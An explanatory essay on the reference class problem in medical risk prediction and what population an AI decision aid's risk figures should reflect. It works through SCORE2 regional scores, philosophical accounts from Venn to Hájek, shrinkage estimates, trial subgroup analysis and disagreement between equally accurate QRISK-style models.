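# Which reference population should an AI decision aid's risk judgments reflect?

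## Why a risk figure always refers to a population

A medical risk figure is the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as a heart attack, within a set time. Doctors usually take such figures from clinical scores, which are formulas that researchers fit to the records of earlier patients. A person can also ask a chatbot. The term *decision aid* covers both, along with any other system that gives someone a risk estimate or a recommendation. In every case, the figure is based on the observed outcomes of a group of other people, called the *reference class*. Everyone belongs to many groups with different outcome rates, so the figure depends on which group is used. This is the *reference class problem*, which is much older than computers.

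Suppose a 50-year-old man who smokes, grew up in Romania and now lives in Spain asks an AI assistant whether his heart risk calls for treatment. His systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg, his total cholesterol 5.5 mmol/L and his HDL cholesterol 1.3 mmol/L. SCORE2, a European score for people with no known cardiovascular disease, has separate versions for groups of countries with lower and higher rates of that disease. For a man with exactly these measurements, *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021) gives a ten-year risk of 5.9% in low-risk countries, which include Spain, and 14.0% in very-high-risk countries, which include Romania. Only the group of countries differs between the two calculations. Evigrade's *SCORE2 (10-year cardiovascular risk for Europe)* lists the score's inputs as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, so there is nowhere to enter that he has lived in both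 places.

### From a group to a person

*The Risk GP Model* (Fuller and Flores, 2015) reconstructs how doctors reason from a study to a patient. The reasoning starts from the absolute risk, which is the number of people in a population who had the outcome divided by the number of people in that population. (*Base rate* is the more general name for how often an outcome occurs in a stated population.) Researchers measure the absolute risk in the people they study. The doctor assumes that the same frequency will hold in some wider target population, then uses it as the probability for one member of that population. On the Framingham scale, an American heart score, about 25% of untreated women with 19 risk points have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The doctor therefore tells a woman with 19 points that her risk is 25%.

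Her doctor's last move has a simple form:

1. A share *p* of group *G* has the outcome.
2. This person belongs to *G*.
3. So the probability that this person will have the outcome is *p*.

The argument runs into trouble when the same person also belongs to a group *H*, in which the share is a different number, *q*. Both sets of premises can be true, but the two conclusions can't both be true if each is meant to give *the* probability for this person. The form of the argument gives no reason to prefer *G* to *H*. The man in Spain, for example, belongs both to the 50-year-old smokers who live in a low-risk country and to those who grew up in a very-high-risk one.

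Applying a group's risk figure to one member also assumes that the patient is a random draw from the group. That is reasonable if membership of the group is all anyone knows about him. But the assistant knows where he grew up, and few smokers in Spain share that history.

One might hope to settle the matter by checking which figure is accurate. The usual check is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it for any finite set of events. Write *p*ᵢ for the prediction about person *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if that person has the outcome and 0 if not. The predictions are calibrated on the set when

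Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ,

that is, when the predicted risks add up to the number of events that actually occur. If the 5.9% is calibrated, then among 1,000 men with these measurements in low-risk countries about 59 will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. If the 14.0% is calibrated, about 140 of 1,000 such men in very-high-risk countries will. Both figures can pass. Somebody has to name the set before the sum means anything, so calibration cannot do the choosing. It is also a rather undemanding test by itself. As Höltgen notes of rain forecasts, a forecaster who quotes the same base rate every day can be perfectly calibrated, and people could still make better decisions with a finer forecast.

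### Alfred at the rodeo

Philosophers often illustrate the problem with a non-medical case. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which many spectators got in without paying, and in 2020 Bolinger gave a version that shows how the payment rates of different groups can conflict. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, one of the attendees, is both a Canadian and a scout. What is the probability that he did not pay?

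| Group | Paid | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 10 of 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Canadians | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Boy Scouts | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |

The natural reply is to look at Canadian scouts, since that group uses everything known about him. Alfred is the only one, so there are no data on it apart from the very fact in question. (Taken literally, the totals give the answer away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, yet only ten people paid, so somebody who was both must have paid, and only Alfred was both. With eleven payers instead of ten the puzzle works, and the three probabilities stay as they were, to within rounding.)

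One can set aside the figure for the whole crowd, because the crowd contains both smaller groups. Choosing between the figures for the scouts and the Canadians is harder, because neither group contains the other. The same problem arises for the man in Spain. He belongs to two overlapping groups, people who live in Spain and people who grew up in Romania, and the overlap is small compared with either group.

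In Alfred's case, only the risk figure differs between groups, but the best choice can differ too. *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances* (2020) describes a sick woman of 35, white and university-educated, who lives in Boston and can take only one of two drugs. Drug A may work better among educated white women in Boston, while drug B works better among educated white women under 40. If no one has data on a narrower group, these two equally specific descriptions of her support opposite choices.

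The English logician John Venn described the general problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any thing or event has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was also medical. He considered the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Smith can be counted among Englishmen of fifty or among consumptives, and the two groups have very different survival rates. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, wrote in 1949 that to find a probability for a single future event we "must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class", and different classes will yield different probabilities. He proposed choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the woman in Boston belongs to two classes that fit that description.

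### Two problems under one name

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguished two problems that people tend to confuse. The metaphysical problem is whether a single event has one true probability, given that the number varies with the class. The epistemic problem is which of the class-relative probabilities should guide a person who has to form a belief or act. Even if the event has no single true probability, the epistemic problem remains, because the man in Spain still has to decide about treatment.

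Hájek addressed his title to everyone who thought that only frequentists had this problem. Frequentists define probability as frequency within a class, so they clearly have to choose a class. A propensity theorist takes probability to be a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but has to specify the set-up, and different specifications give different tendencies. A subjectivist takes probability to be a degree of belief, or *credence*, and seems able to avoid choosing a class by requiring only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. But credences that meet only this requirement are no guide to anything. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, which is consistent as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. A subjectivist who also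 requires credences to fit the evidence has to specify which frequencies they should fit, and that again means choosing a class.

Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, one should ask for the probability that John Smith lives to sixty-one *given that* he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty, not for the probability that he lives to sixty-one without any condition. Höltgen objects that even this does not settle the number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description. For Höltgen, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines a way of describing the case with a way of turning the description into a number. Höltgen also argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, since one can pick a method expected to be calibrated on the sets one cares about. This seems right as practical advice,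 but it helps only someone who already knows which sets those are, and that was the unresolved question for the man in Spain.

### Whether one patient has a risk

Some doctors have concluded that it is a mistake to speak of "your risk." Stern (2012), a cardiovascular physician at the University of Michigan, holds that patients have no individual risk except in Mendelian inheritance, where known laws fix the odds. All other risks depend on the factors in the model and change with them, sometimes by a lot, and adding more factors does not remove this dependence. Stern would rather have doctors work from clinically important subgroups and decide on treatment for high blood pressure, for instance, mainly from the blood pressure itself. But people with a given blood pressure are also a group, defined by one trait instead of several. The proposal may make medicine simpler, but doctors would still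 have to choose a reference population.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) agree with Stern on the central point. They write that a model's estimate is the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values, and that a different set of predictors means a different group. But they conclude, more mildly than Stern, that a model can improve decisions across a population even though its figure for any one patient is not truly personal.

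Sniderman, D'Agostino and Pencina claimed in the medical journal *JAMA* that probability means nothing for one person. Bill Gardner disagrees in The Incidental Economist's *The problem with guidelines*. He gives the Bayesian reply that it is rational to use a probability to express a belief about a single future event; otherwise "this patient will probably survive the operation" would be nonsense. Gardner thinks the problem is that models leave out factors that matter. Ten patients who match on every factor in a model may have an average risk of 10% because one has a risk of 50%, five have 10% and four have none. The group figure is then wrong for half of them. It may still be the best estimate available, and Gardner warns doctors against assuming that they can do better unaided.

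The 50% in the example would presumably come from a further trait that the model missed, so it would be the risk for a narrower group. If heart attacks are fully determined by causes, one patient's risk is actually 100% and the other nine patients' risk is zero, and any figure in between reflects how much someone knows about the patient.

Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, develops this idea into an account of what a patient's probability is. Fuller raises three objections to the way doctors talk about risk, as if it were a physical property of the patient, a propensity that a drug can lower. First, heart attacks come from mechanisms such as the rupture of a fatty plaque, and nobody has shown that these mechanisms are chancy. Second, even if they are, the average propensity in a group may be a poor estimate for most of its members, since the frequency of heart attack or stroke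 ranges from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups. Third, medical studies don't measure propensities. They count outcomes in a group and don't examine any particular patient to learn that patient's chances, as one can examine a die to learn its chances.

Fuller proposes reading the figure as a rational credence, the degree of belief a person should have if the study is their evidence. A decision aid from the Mayo Clinic shows 3 heart attacks per 100 people over ten years without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and 2 per 100 with it. For Fuller these are two credences, one for each course of action, and a patient can compare them without supposing that the drug lowers a risk that exists inside the body. The patient also doesn't have to believe that the drug prevents a heart attack in exactly one person in a hundred, because the same net difference would appear if it prevented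 three heart attacks and caused two.

Devanesan replies that this settles only the undisputed case, in which a doctor knows nothing but the frequency in one group and should believe accordingly. But a rational credence has to take in everything known about the patient, who may come from a group with a 3% risk and also have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete. Each fact brings its own frequency, and calling the result a credence does not combine these frequencies. Devanesan compares this to a patient who takes two drugs. Their effects may add up, cancel out or do harm, and data on each drug alone cannot show which. The doctor needs a model of how the causes work together.

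Devanesan is right about the choice of group, and Fuller half concedes this by admitting that a credence set to the group's frequency reflects a fact about the population and none peculiar to the person. Fuller's account still works as an account of meaning, since it explains how "14%" can be a sensible thing to say about one man. Devanesan goes too far in holding that no credence is rational without evidence on the interaction, because a patient who must act will rely on some estimate, if only a range. The demand for a causal model is useful, however, because whether 5.9% or 14.0% is more accurate for the man in Spain depends on how much of the gap between the countries comes from early life, how much from diet and habits that he may have kept, and how much from the medical care he now gets. SCORE2's regional versions do not separate these.

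A person can still correctly call a risk their own. The actor Angelina Jolie reported that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen concludes that she could rightly take it as her risk, as long as "her risk" means the output of a method that her doctors chose. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and given her a different number.

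### The probability and the caution

Suppose the assistant settles on 5.9%. This figure alone does not tell the man whether his risk calls for treatment, which is what he asked. The answer also depends on the *action threshold*, the probability above which treating is better than not treating. Counting heart attacks cannot determine that threshold, because it depends on how bad a heart attack would be for him, how much he minds a daily tablet and its side effects, and how much expected benefit he would give up to avoid the worst outcome. Someone also has to decide whether the threshold should reflect his own attitudes or a level of caution chosen for everyone who might receive the same advice.

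The choice of population for estimating the probability is thus separate from the choice of whose interests and attitudes set the level of caution. Spanish data may give the best estimate for a man who is far more cautious than most people in Spain. A health service might use the same data but choose its threshold with millions of patients in mind. The two choices are easy to confuse because either can move the advice in the same direction. If an assistant tells the man his risk is 14% because its designers think it safer to overstate, and he then applies his own caution to that figure, he has no way of knowing that caution has been counted twice.

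## How closely the comparison group should match the person

Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule can produce ties, as in the Boston case, but a more common problem is that the more facts a class takes into account, the fewer people belong to it. Ten yes-or-no traits divide a population into 1,024 groups, and twenty divide it into more than a million. As traits are added, even a national register soon has no one else who matches the man in Spain, and his own outcome over the next ten years isn't known yet, so his class contains no data from which to estimate his risk.

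In an invented example, a register contains 10,000 fifty-year-old men who smoke, 8% of whom had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It also contains another 25 such men who, like him, grew up in Romania and moved to Spain. Five of those 25 (20%) had a heart attack or stroke. The assistant could tell him 8%, 20%, or something in between.

### Reliable statistics and relevant traits

In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996), the computer scientists Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues find Reichenbach's rule sensible in simple cases but point out that it is hard to define which statistics are "suitable" for it. If any statistic that rules something out is suitable, then a tiny class whose rate is known only to lie between 1% and 99% takes precedence over a huge class with a rate of 8%, which is absurd.

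A minimum size would avoid that, but one man's record could then change the estimate far more than it should. If the minimum is 1,000, the assistant has to quote the wide group's 8% when the register contains 999 men with his history. With one more man, it has to switch to the narrow group's figure, which might be 20%.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed limiting the class by relevance instead. Within a class *A*, a trait *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* when

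P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*),

that is, when knowing about *C* changes the probability of *B*. Salmon's advice was to divide *A* by every trait known to be relevant and by no others, and to use the resulting *homogeneous* class. A heavy smoker of 40 who wonders whether he will live another fifteen years should take his smoking into account and ignore the day of the week on which he was born. This is an improvement on Reichenbach, since every restriction on the class now needs a reason.

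But Salmon's definition concerns true frequencies, and the assistant only has samples. In a sample, nearly any trait shifts the frequency a little, so the rule would count almost every trait as relevant. Designers could instead count only traits whose shift is too large to be plausible as chance. If the true rate among men with his history were 8%, a group of 25 would have five or more events only about 4.5% of the time, so five events look like fairly good evidence that the history matters. However, designers who check twenty irrelevant traits, each shared by 25 men, should expect about one of them to look just as relevant. And a trait that does raise the risk by two or three points would usually go unnoticed in a group that small.

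### Shonubi's seven earlier trips

An American drug case shows how badly people can disagree about the right class. In December 1991, customs officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen carrying a little over 427 grams of heroin. Trial evidence indicated that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight trips, but nobody had weighed the first seven loads.

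The trial judge first multiplied the known load by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. The appeals court rejected this estimate because it lacked "specific evidence." The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. The appeals court rejected that too. The judge then gave way, but protested that the demand for specific evidence had no legal basis.

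The first estimate used the narrowest possible class, Shonubi himself, with a single observation. The second used a much larger class of other people, and it isn't obvious why it should have used that class. The court could have looked at all smugglers at the airport, or at Nigerian smugglers at every airport. It could also have looked at toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since that was Shonubi's day job, and the expected amount of heroin would have been roughly zero.

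Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that better statistics could not have settled the matter, because the demand for specific evidence expresses legal values, above all personal autonomy. On this account, a court that reasons from group membership alone fails to treat people as individuals. That may well be right about punishment, where a court can refuse to count the seven trips and accept that a guilty man might get a shorter sentence than he deserves. But in medicine, an assistant that refuses to use other people's records has nothing to tell the man in Spain, who must still decide whether to take a tablet.

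The legal scholar Edward Cheng, who also worked from the Shonubi case, suggested in 2009 that choosing a reference class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. Each trait that defines a class, such as nationality or airport, becomes a variable in a model that predicts the outcome. Statisticians already have methods for deciding which variables to keep. Cheng recommended the Akaike information criterion,

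AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. Lower is better. An extra variable therefore has to raise ln *L* by more than 1 to be worth including, which discourages *overfitting*, the mistake of treating chance features of a sample as real differences. James Franklin made a related proposal in 2010: start with every available variable and let a selection method discard those that don't help.

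This is an advance because it replaces an argument about words with a calculation. It works less well for the men in the register. Giving the 25 men their own rate raises ln *L* by about 1.8, so AIC favours the separate rate and the assistant should say 20%. The Bayesian information criterion, which is just as standard, has a penalty that grows with the sample. With about 10,000 people the gain would have to exceed 4.6, so under this criterion the assistant should say 8%. AIC is designed for prediction, which is a point in Cheng's favour. Still, it is strange that the assistant must choose either 20% or 8% when five events among 25 men are clearly only limited evidence.

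### Bias, variance and a compromise

The 8% comes from so many people that chance hardly affects it, but men with this history may have a different rate. This error is called *bias*, and adding more men to the wide group doesn't reduce it. The 20% is an unbiased estimate of the rate for men with this history, but another 25 of them could easily have had two events or seven. The spread of results that chance would produce in repeated samples is the *variance*. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* (Watson and Holmes, 2020) describes the extreme case of estimating a treatment's effect from the patient alone. The bias is then zero and the variance infinite, because doctors observe only one outcome.

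Since the two errors have different sources, one can mix the two figures and do better than either. The method is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls the small group's figure towards the large group's. Let *m* be the wide group's rate, *x* the observed rate in the narrow group and θ the narrow group's true rate, which nobody knows. The mixed estimate is

*wx* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. Two quantities determine the best weight. One is the sampling variance *s*², which measures how far *x* typically strays from θ by chance. The other is τ², the variance of true rates between groups of this kind, which measures how far θ typically lies from *m*. If the two sorts of error are unrelated, the average squared error of the mixed estimate is

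*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²τ².

A larger *w* lets in more chance error, and a smaller one lets in more bias. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *ws*² = (1 − *w*)τ², and therefore

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

So the weight on the narrow group is the variance of true rates between groups, divided by that variance plus the sampling variance.

Suppose true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so τ² = 0.03² = 0.0009. The sampling variance of a rate near 8% among 25 people is 0.08 × 0.92 / 25, or about 0.0029. The weight is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0029), or about 0.23, so the estimate is 8% plus 0.23 of the 12-point gap between 8% and the observed 20%, or about 10.8%. With 2,500 similar men and the same observed rate, the sampling variance is a hundred times smaller and the estimate stays close to 20%.

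| | 25 similar men | 2,500 similar men |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 20% | 20% |
| Weight on that rate | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Shrunken estimate | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| Typical error of the observed rate | 5.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Typical error of the wide group's 8% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Typical error of the shrunken estimate | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

With 25 men in the narrow group, the wide group's figure alone is better than the narrow group's alone, even though it ignores the man's history completely. In the formula, the wide group counts as much as about 82 additional men with a rate of 8%, so the two groups have equal weight once the narrow group has about 82 members. Each additional man shifts the estimate slightly, with no sudden switch from one group to the other.

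The difference can change the advice. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, the wide group's 8% is too low to justify it, but the shrunken estimate of 10.8% is high enough. The case for treatment is fragile, though, because the typical error of 2.6 points is larger than the estimate's distance from the threshold. The estimate would also fall to 9.4% if true rates varied between groups by 2 points instead of 3, or to 9.5% if the sampling variance were computed from the observed 20% instead of the 8%. One reason to use the 8% is that the 20% is the number in doubt, but an assistant that simply announced "treat" would be hiding how close the decision was.

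### What to shrink towards

Somebody has to choose the target for shrinkage, because the formula doesn't supply one. The man in Spain could just as well belong to a wide group of people in very-high-risk countries. If SCORE2's two figures for him are the targets, and the 25 men and the 3-point spread stay the same, shrinking towards the 5.9% for low-risk countries gives just under 10%, and shrinking towards the 14.0% for very-high-risk countries gives 14.9%. These answers are about 5 points apart, compared with 8 for the SCORE2 figures themselves. The choice would hardly matter with 2,500 similar men, but the target has the most influence where data are scarce, which is also where shrinkage is most useful.

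The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the method famous with baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how each would bat for the rest of it. They shrank each player's average towards the group average of .265, keeping only about a fifth of the difference. For 16 of the 18 players, the shrunken figure was closer to the later result than the original average was, and the total squared error fell by a factor of about 3.5.

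Roberto Clemente had the best start, batting .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .294, but he went on to hit .346, so the shrunken estimate was about as far off as the original. Clemente had already won four batting titles, so his own earlier seasons would have been a more sensible target than the first weeks of 17 other players. Efron and Morris also discussed adding an unrelated figure, the share of foreign cars in a sample from Chicago. Shrinkage would still guarantee a lower expected total error, but not a lower expected error for any one player. A person who asks about his own heart has no interest in the total, so it matters a lot to him whether the other groups are comparable.

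The same judgment affects the 3-point spread. Analysts estimate the spread from the observed rates of many groups, after subtracting the variation that chance alone would cause. The more the included groups differ from one another, the larger the spread and the more weight the man's own group gets. In the example, the advice to treat holds only if the spread is at least about 2.4 points. The reference class problem remains, but it is now a question about which groups resemble each other, which data can help answer.

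### Subgroups in clinical trials

Doctors face the same trade-off when they ask who will benefit from a treatment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the outcomes. The simplest way to use the result is to treat everyone who could have joined the trial as one reference class and expect each of them to get the average benefit. Researchers then usually look for exceptions one trait at a time, comparing men with women and old patients with young ones.

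This produces many false exceptions. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only about a 30% chance of detecting an equally large difference in effect between two subgroups of equal size. Suppose researchers test 100 traits in such a trial, five of which really change the treatment's effect by that much. On average they will detect one or two of the five, but at the usual 5% significance level they will also get nearly five false alarms from the other 95, so about three quarters of their discoveries will be wrong. The investigators in ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, illustrated the problem by dividing patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared not to help Geminis and Libras. Researchers have also reported more plausible exceptions that did not hold up, such as the claim that aspirin doesn't prevent second strokes in women.

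An average result can hide large differences between patients even when a trial finds no exceptions to it. In DANAMI-2, a Danish trial, doctors gave patients with a major heart attack either clot-dissolving drugs or angioplasty, a procedure that opens the blocked artery. No single trait seemed to change the benefit of angioplasty. A later analysis combined several traits into a score for the risk of death. Angioplasty did not reduce mortality for the three quarters of patients with lower scores, but it cut mortality by about 10 percentage points for the rest. Men and women had similar average results because both groups contained high-risk and low-risk patients.

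A panel of 16 experts tried to turn this lesson into rules in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020). The statement describes two methods, both of which start by defining the reference classes. In *risk modelling*, researchers combine many traits into one predicted risk of the bad outcome, then compare the treatment's benefit at different levels of that risk. In *effect modelling*, they let individual traits directly change the size of the treatment's effect.

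Risk modelling estimates the absolute benefit of a treatment by multiplying a patient's untreated risk by the proportion of it that the treatment removes. If a statin removed a quarter of every patient's risk, the man in Spain would gain about 1.5 percentage points if his untreated risk were 5.9%, and 3.5 points if it were 14.0%. This doesn't require searching for traits that make statins work better, and that search produces most of the false discoveries. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs. Mortality was 7.3% with the older drug and 6.3% with the newer one, an average benefit of one point. The benefit ranged from 0.2 points in the lowest-risk quarter of patients to 2.4 points in the highest-risk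 quarter.

The boundaries between quarters are arbitrary. Watson and Holmes avoid them by centring each patient's reference class on that patient's own risk and giving other patients less weight the further their risk is from that centre. A narrower window reduces bias but leaves fewer effective observations.

For trials that show an overall benefit, Kent and colleagues generally recommend risk modelling, preferably with a model that other researchers developed on separate data. If no such model exists, the trial's researchers can build one, but they should use patients from both arms and leave out which treatment each patient received. A model built only on untreated patients overfits, giving high risk scores to some who were merely unlucky. Among patients with high scores, the untreated ones then look worse than the treated ones, so a useless drug appears to help people at high risk. The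 panel also wants researchers to report benefits in absolute terms and to check the risk model against the population in which doctors will use it. It endorses effect modelling only for traits with very credible prior evidence, and warns that the more flexible versions need shrinkage or a second set of data.

Risk modelling assumes that predicted risk is the trait worth sorting patients by. In the companion paper that sets out the reasoning, *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement*, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) stress that researchers should test whether the relative effect is constant across levels of risk, since the causes of the outcome may differ between high-risk and low-risk patients. They also note that a finer estimate changes many decisions if the average patient is close to the threshold, but few if the average patient is far from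 it.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and together analysed 162 trials. Researchers claimed to have found differences in benefit in 23 risk-modelling analyses and 31 effect-modelling ones. The reviewers judged 20 of the 23 credible (87%), but only 10 of the 31 (32%). The comparison is somewhat tilted towards risk modelling, because the criteria favour analyses that test few traits and have a prior rationale, as risk modelling does by design. One of the reviewers also led the PATH panel. Perhaps more tellingly, nine of the ten credible effect models had passed a test on patients from outside the original data. Elsewhere, two teams applied the same machine-learning method to the same pair of blood-pressure trials, and only one of them found any differences in benefit.

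Some results also contradict the simple arithmetic. In a trial of implanted defibrillators for heart failure, the devices mainly reduced deaths among patients in the middle of the risk range. Patients at very high risk may have been too ill for a defibrillator to save.

In six trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, a risk model picked out 36% of patients who would gain almost nothing. An effect model did better on new patients because it used C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that the risk model did not include. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* (2026) notes the irony that a method designed to consider many traits together ended up selecting only this one. A single trait can sometimes be the right way to divide patients, but researchers need much more than one trial's subgroup table to identify it.

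### Whether deep neural networks escape the trade-off

The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which are machine-learning models with many layers of adjustable weights, can sometimes avoid the compromise. Modern datasets often record thousands of features for each individual, so the reference class can be very narrow, and they often contain many individuals, so the statistics can be reliable. Classical methods still have to drop features to avoid overfitting, but large networks often don't. They can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, and beyond a certain size, making them larger can reduce their errors on new cases.

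Buchholz explains this by how programmers train the networks. Training adjusts the weights until it has removed as much error as possible, so the network has to use every feature that helps. Training also tends to end with small weights, which Buchholz takes to mean that features that don't help have little or no influence. The network would then use all the relevant features and only those, which gives Salmon's homogeneous class without sacrificing narrowness or reliability. Buchholz limits the claim to prediction, and to cases in which training succeeds and the network is reliable. The main example is image recognition.

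The argument is persuasive for images but much less so for heart attacks. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it correctly, but a patient's record at 50 is not enough to tell whether he will have a heart attack by 60. Two men with almost identical records can have different outcomes. If both are in the training data, a network that fits the data perfectly has to assign a risk of 100% to the man who had a heart attack and 0% to the other. Such a network may still be good at ranking new patients, but there is little reason to trust its percentages without further adjustment.

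The inference that a network with small weights has picked out the relevant features is also doubtful. When two features carry the same information, the solution with the smallest weights (usually measured by the sum of their squares) splits the influence between them instead of dropping one. When there are more features than people, a model that fits noisy data perfectly will generally give some weight to features that are pure noise. Such a model can still predict well, so the networks may predict well, as Buchholz claims, without finding the homogeneous class.

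A network learns from whichever population its designers trained it on. If that population includes only 25 men with the user's history, the network must supplement what it learns from them with what it has learned from everyone else. In effect, it shrinks his group's figure towards other people's, though nobody has openly chosen the target, and another equally accurate network may do it differently. Large networks can, however, use richer measurements. If a scan of the man's arteries showed how much disease he already has, the country where he grew up would probably matter less to the prediction. This extra evidence about him would make the choice of group less important, but would not settle it.

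### "I am not the average person"

People who hear a figure like 8% often reply that it doesn't apply to them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a reason to distrust this reply. They distinguished the *inside view*, which predicts from the details of the case at hand, from the *outside view*, which predicts from the record of similar cases. Kahneman's example was a team he had joined to write a school textbook. The team, including an expert on such projects, expected to finish in about two years. The expert knew that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had needed at least seven years, but hadn't thought to use this record until Kahneman asked about it. The book took eight years.

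People also have a motive to look for favourable details when judging their health. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were less likely to suffer misfortunes such as an early heart attack and more likely to have good things happen, such as getting a well-paid job. If they were comparing themselves with the typical classmate, many of them must have been wrong.

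Comparing a person with the *average* is trickier, because a few people at very high risk can pull the average up. Among 1,058 patients with a major heart attack at 28 American hospitals, the average predicted risk of dying within 30 days was about 6%, but the median was about 3%. Roughly three quarters of the patients could have correctly said that their risk was below average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that effects of this kind could account for much of the apparent optimism in studies like Weinstein's. Researchers disagree about how much real bias remains.

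Sometimes a detail about one person should override the statistics entirely. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work helped show that simple formulas often predict better than experts, gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula might put the chance that he will go tonight at 90%, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that figure. The broken leg justifies an exception because its effect is large and obvious, and people would agree on its direction before they knew what answer they wanted. Most of what people say about themselves is weaker evidence, and they may leave out important details. A man may mention that he walks to work and forget to mention that his father had a heart attack at 55.

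A decision aid can take such claims seriously by treating them like any other narrow group and weighting them according to the evidence about similar people. It should ask about the father as well as the walking. "I am not the average person" is usually true, but the person's risk could be higher or lower than average. If the man in Spain said it about the 8%, the data in the invented register would support this, and his estimate would rise to 10.8%.

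## When equally accurate models disagree about one person

Suppose two research teams analyse the same register, shrink their estimates towards different groups, and publish scores that predict equally well overall. One score puts the risk for the man in Spain at 9% and the other at 12%. If treatment is worthwhile above 10%, the scores support opposite advice, and their overall accuracy gives him no reason to prefer either. Computer scientists use the term *predictive multiplicity* when models with similar overall accuracy give the same person different predictions.

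### Six models for the same patients

English medical records show how large the differences can be. Doctors in England have used a score called QRISK2 to decide whether to offer a statin, with a threshold of 10% cardiovascular risk over ten years. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested how much a patient's estimated risk depends on the researchers' choice of inputs. They used the records of 3,855,660 patients aged 25 to 84 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Model A had the same inputs as QRISK2, and each of the next four models added more. Model F used the same equation as model E but filled gaps in the records differently. The researchers then scored 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records they had set aside.

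The table follows the women whom model A put at 9–10%. The ranges cover the middle 95% of them.

| Model | What it adds | Risk of these women | Harrell's C, all women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inputs of QRISK2 | 9–10% | 0.86 |
| B | Other inputs of the newer QRISK3, such as migraine and corticosteroid use | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, numbers of medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
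| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
| F | Individual estimates of missing measurements, in place of averages for age, sex and ethnicity | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

Model A's 95% confidence interval for these women was narrow, at about 9.1% to 9.9%, but it covers only the uncertainty that remains after researchers have chosen a model. Under model F, 29% of the same women were at or above the 10% threshold. Of the women with a risk of 10–11% under model A, 57% fell below the threshold under model F. The results for men were similar, and the ranges widened as risk increased. For example, women at 19–20% under model A had risks from 9.7% to 34.4% under model F.

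Calendar year made the most difference. With the other inputs equal, the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year during the study, which would halve it in 17 years. Model A does not include the date, so it in effect compares a patient seen in 2015 with patients going back to 1998. Pate and colleagues estimated that model A would put 6.65 million people in England at or above the threshold in 2016, and that model F would move 3.8 million of them below it. Falling disease rates are a reason to update a score, but they also show that "patients like her" can leave unspecified the years in which those patients lived.

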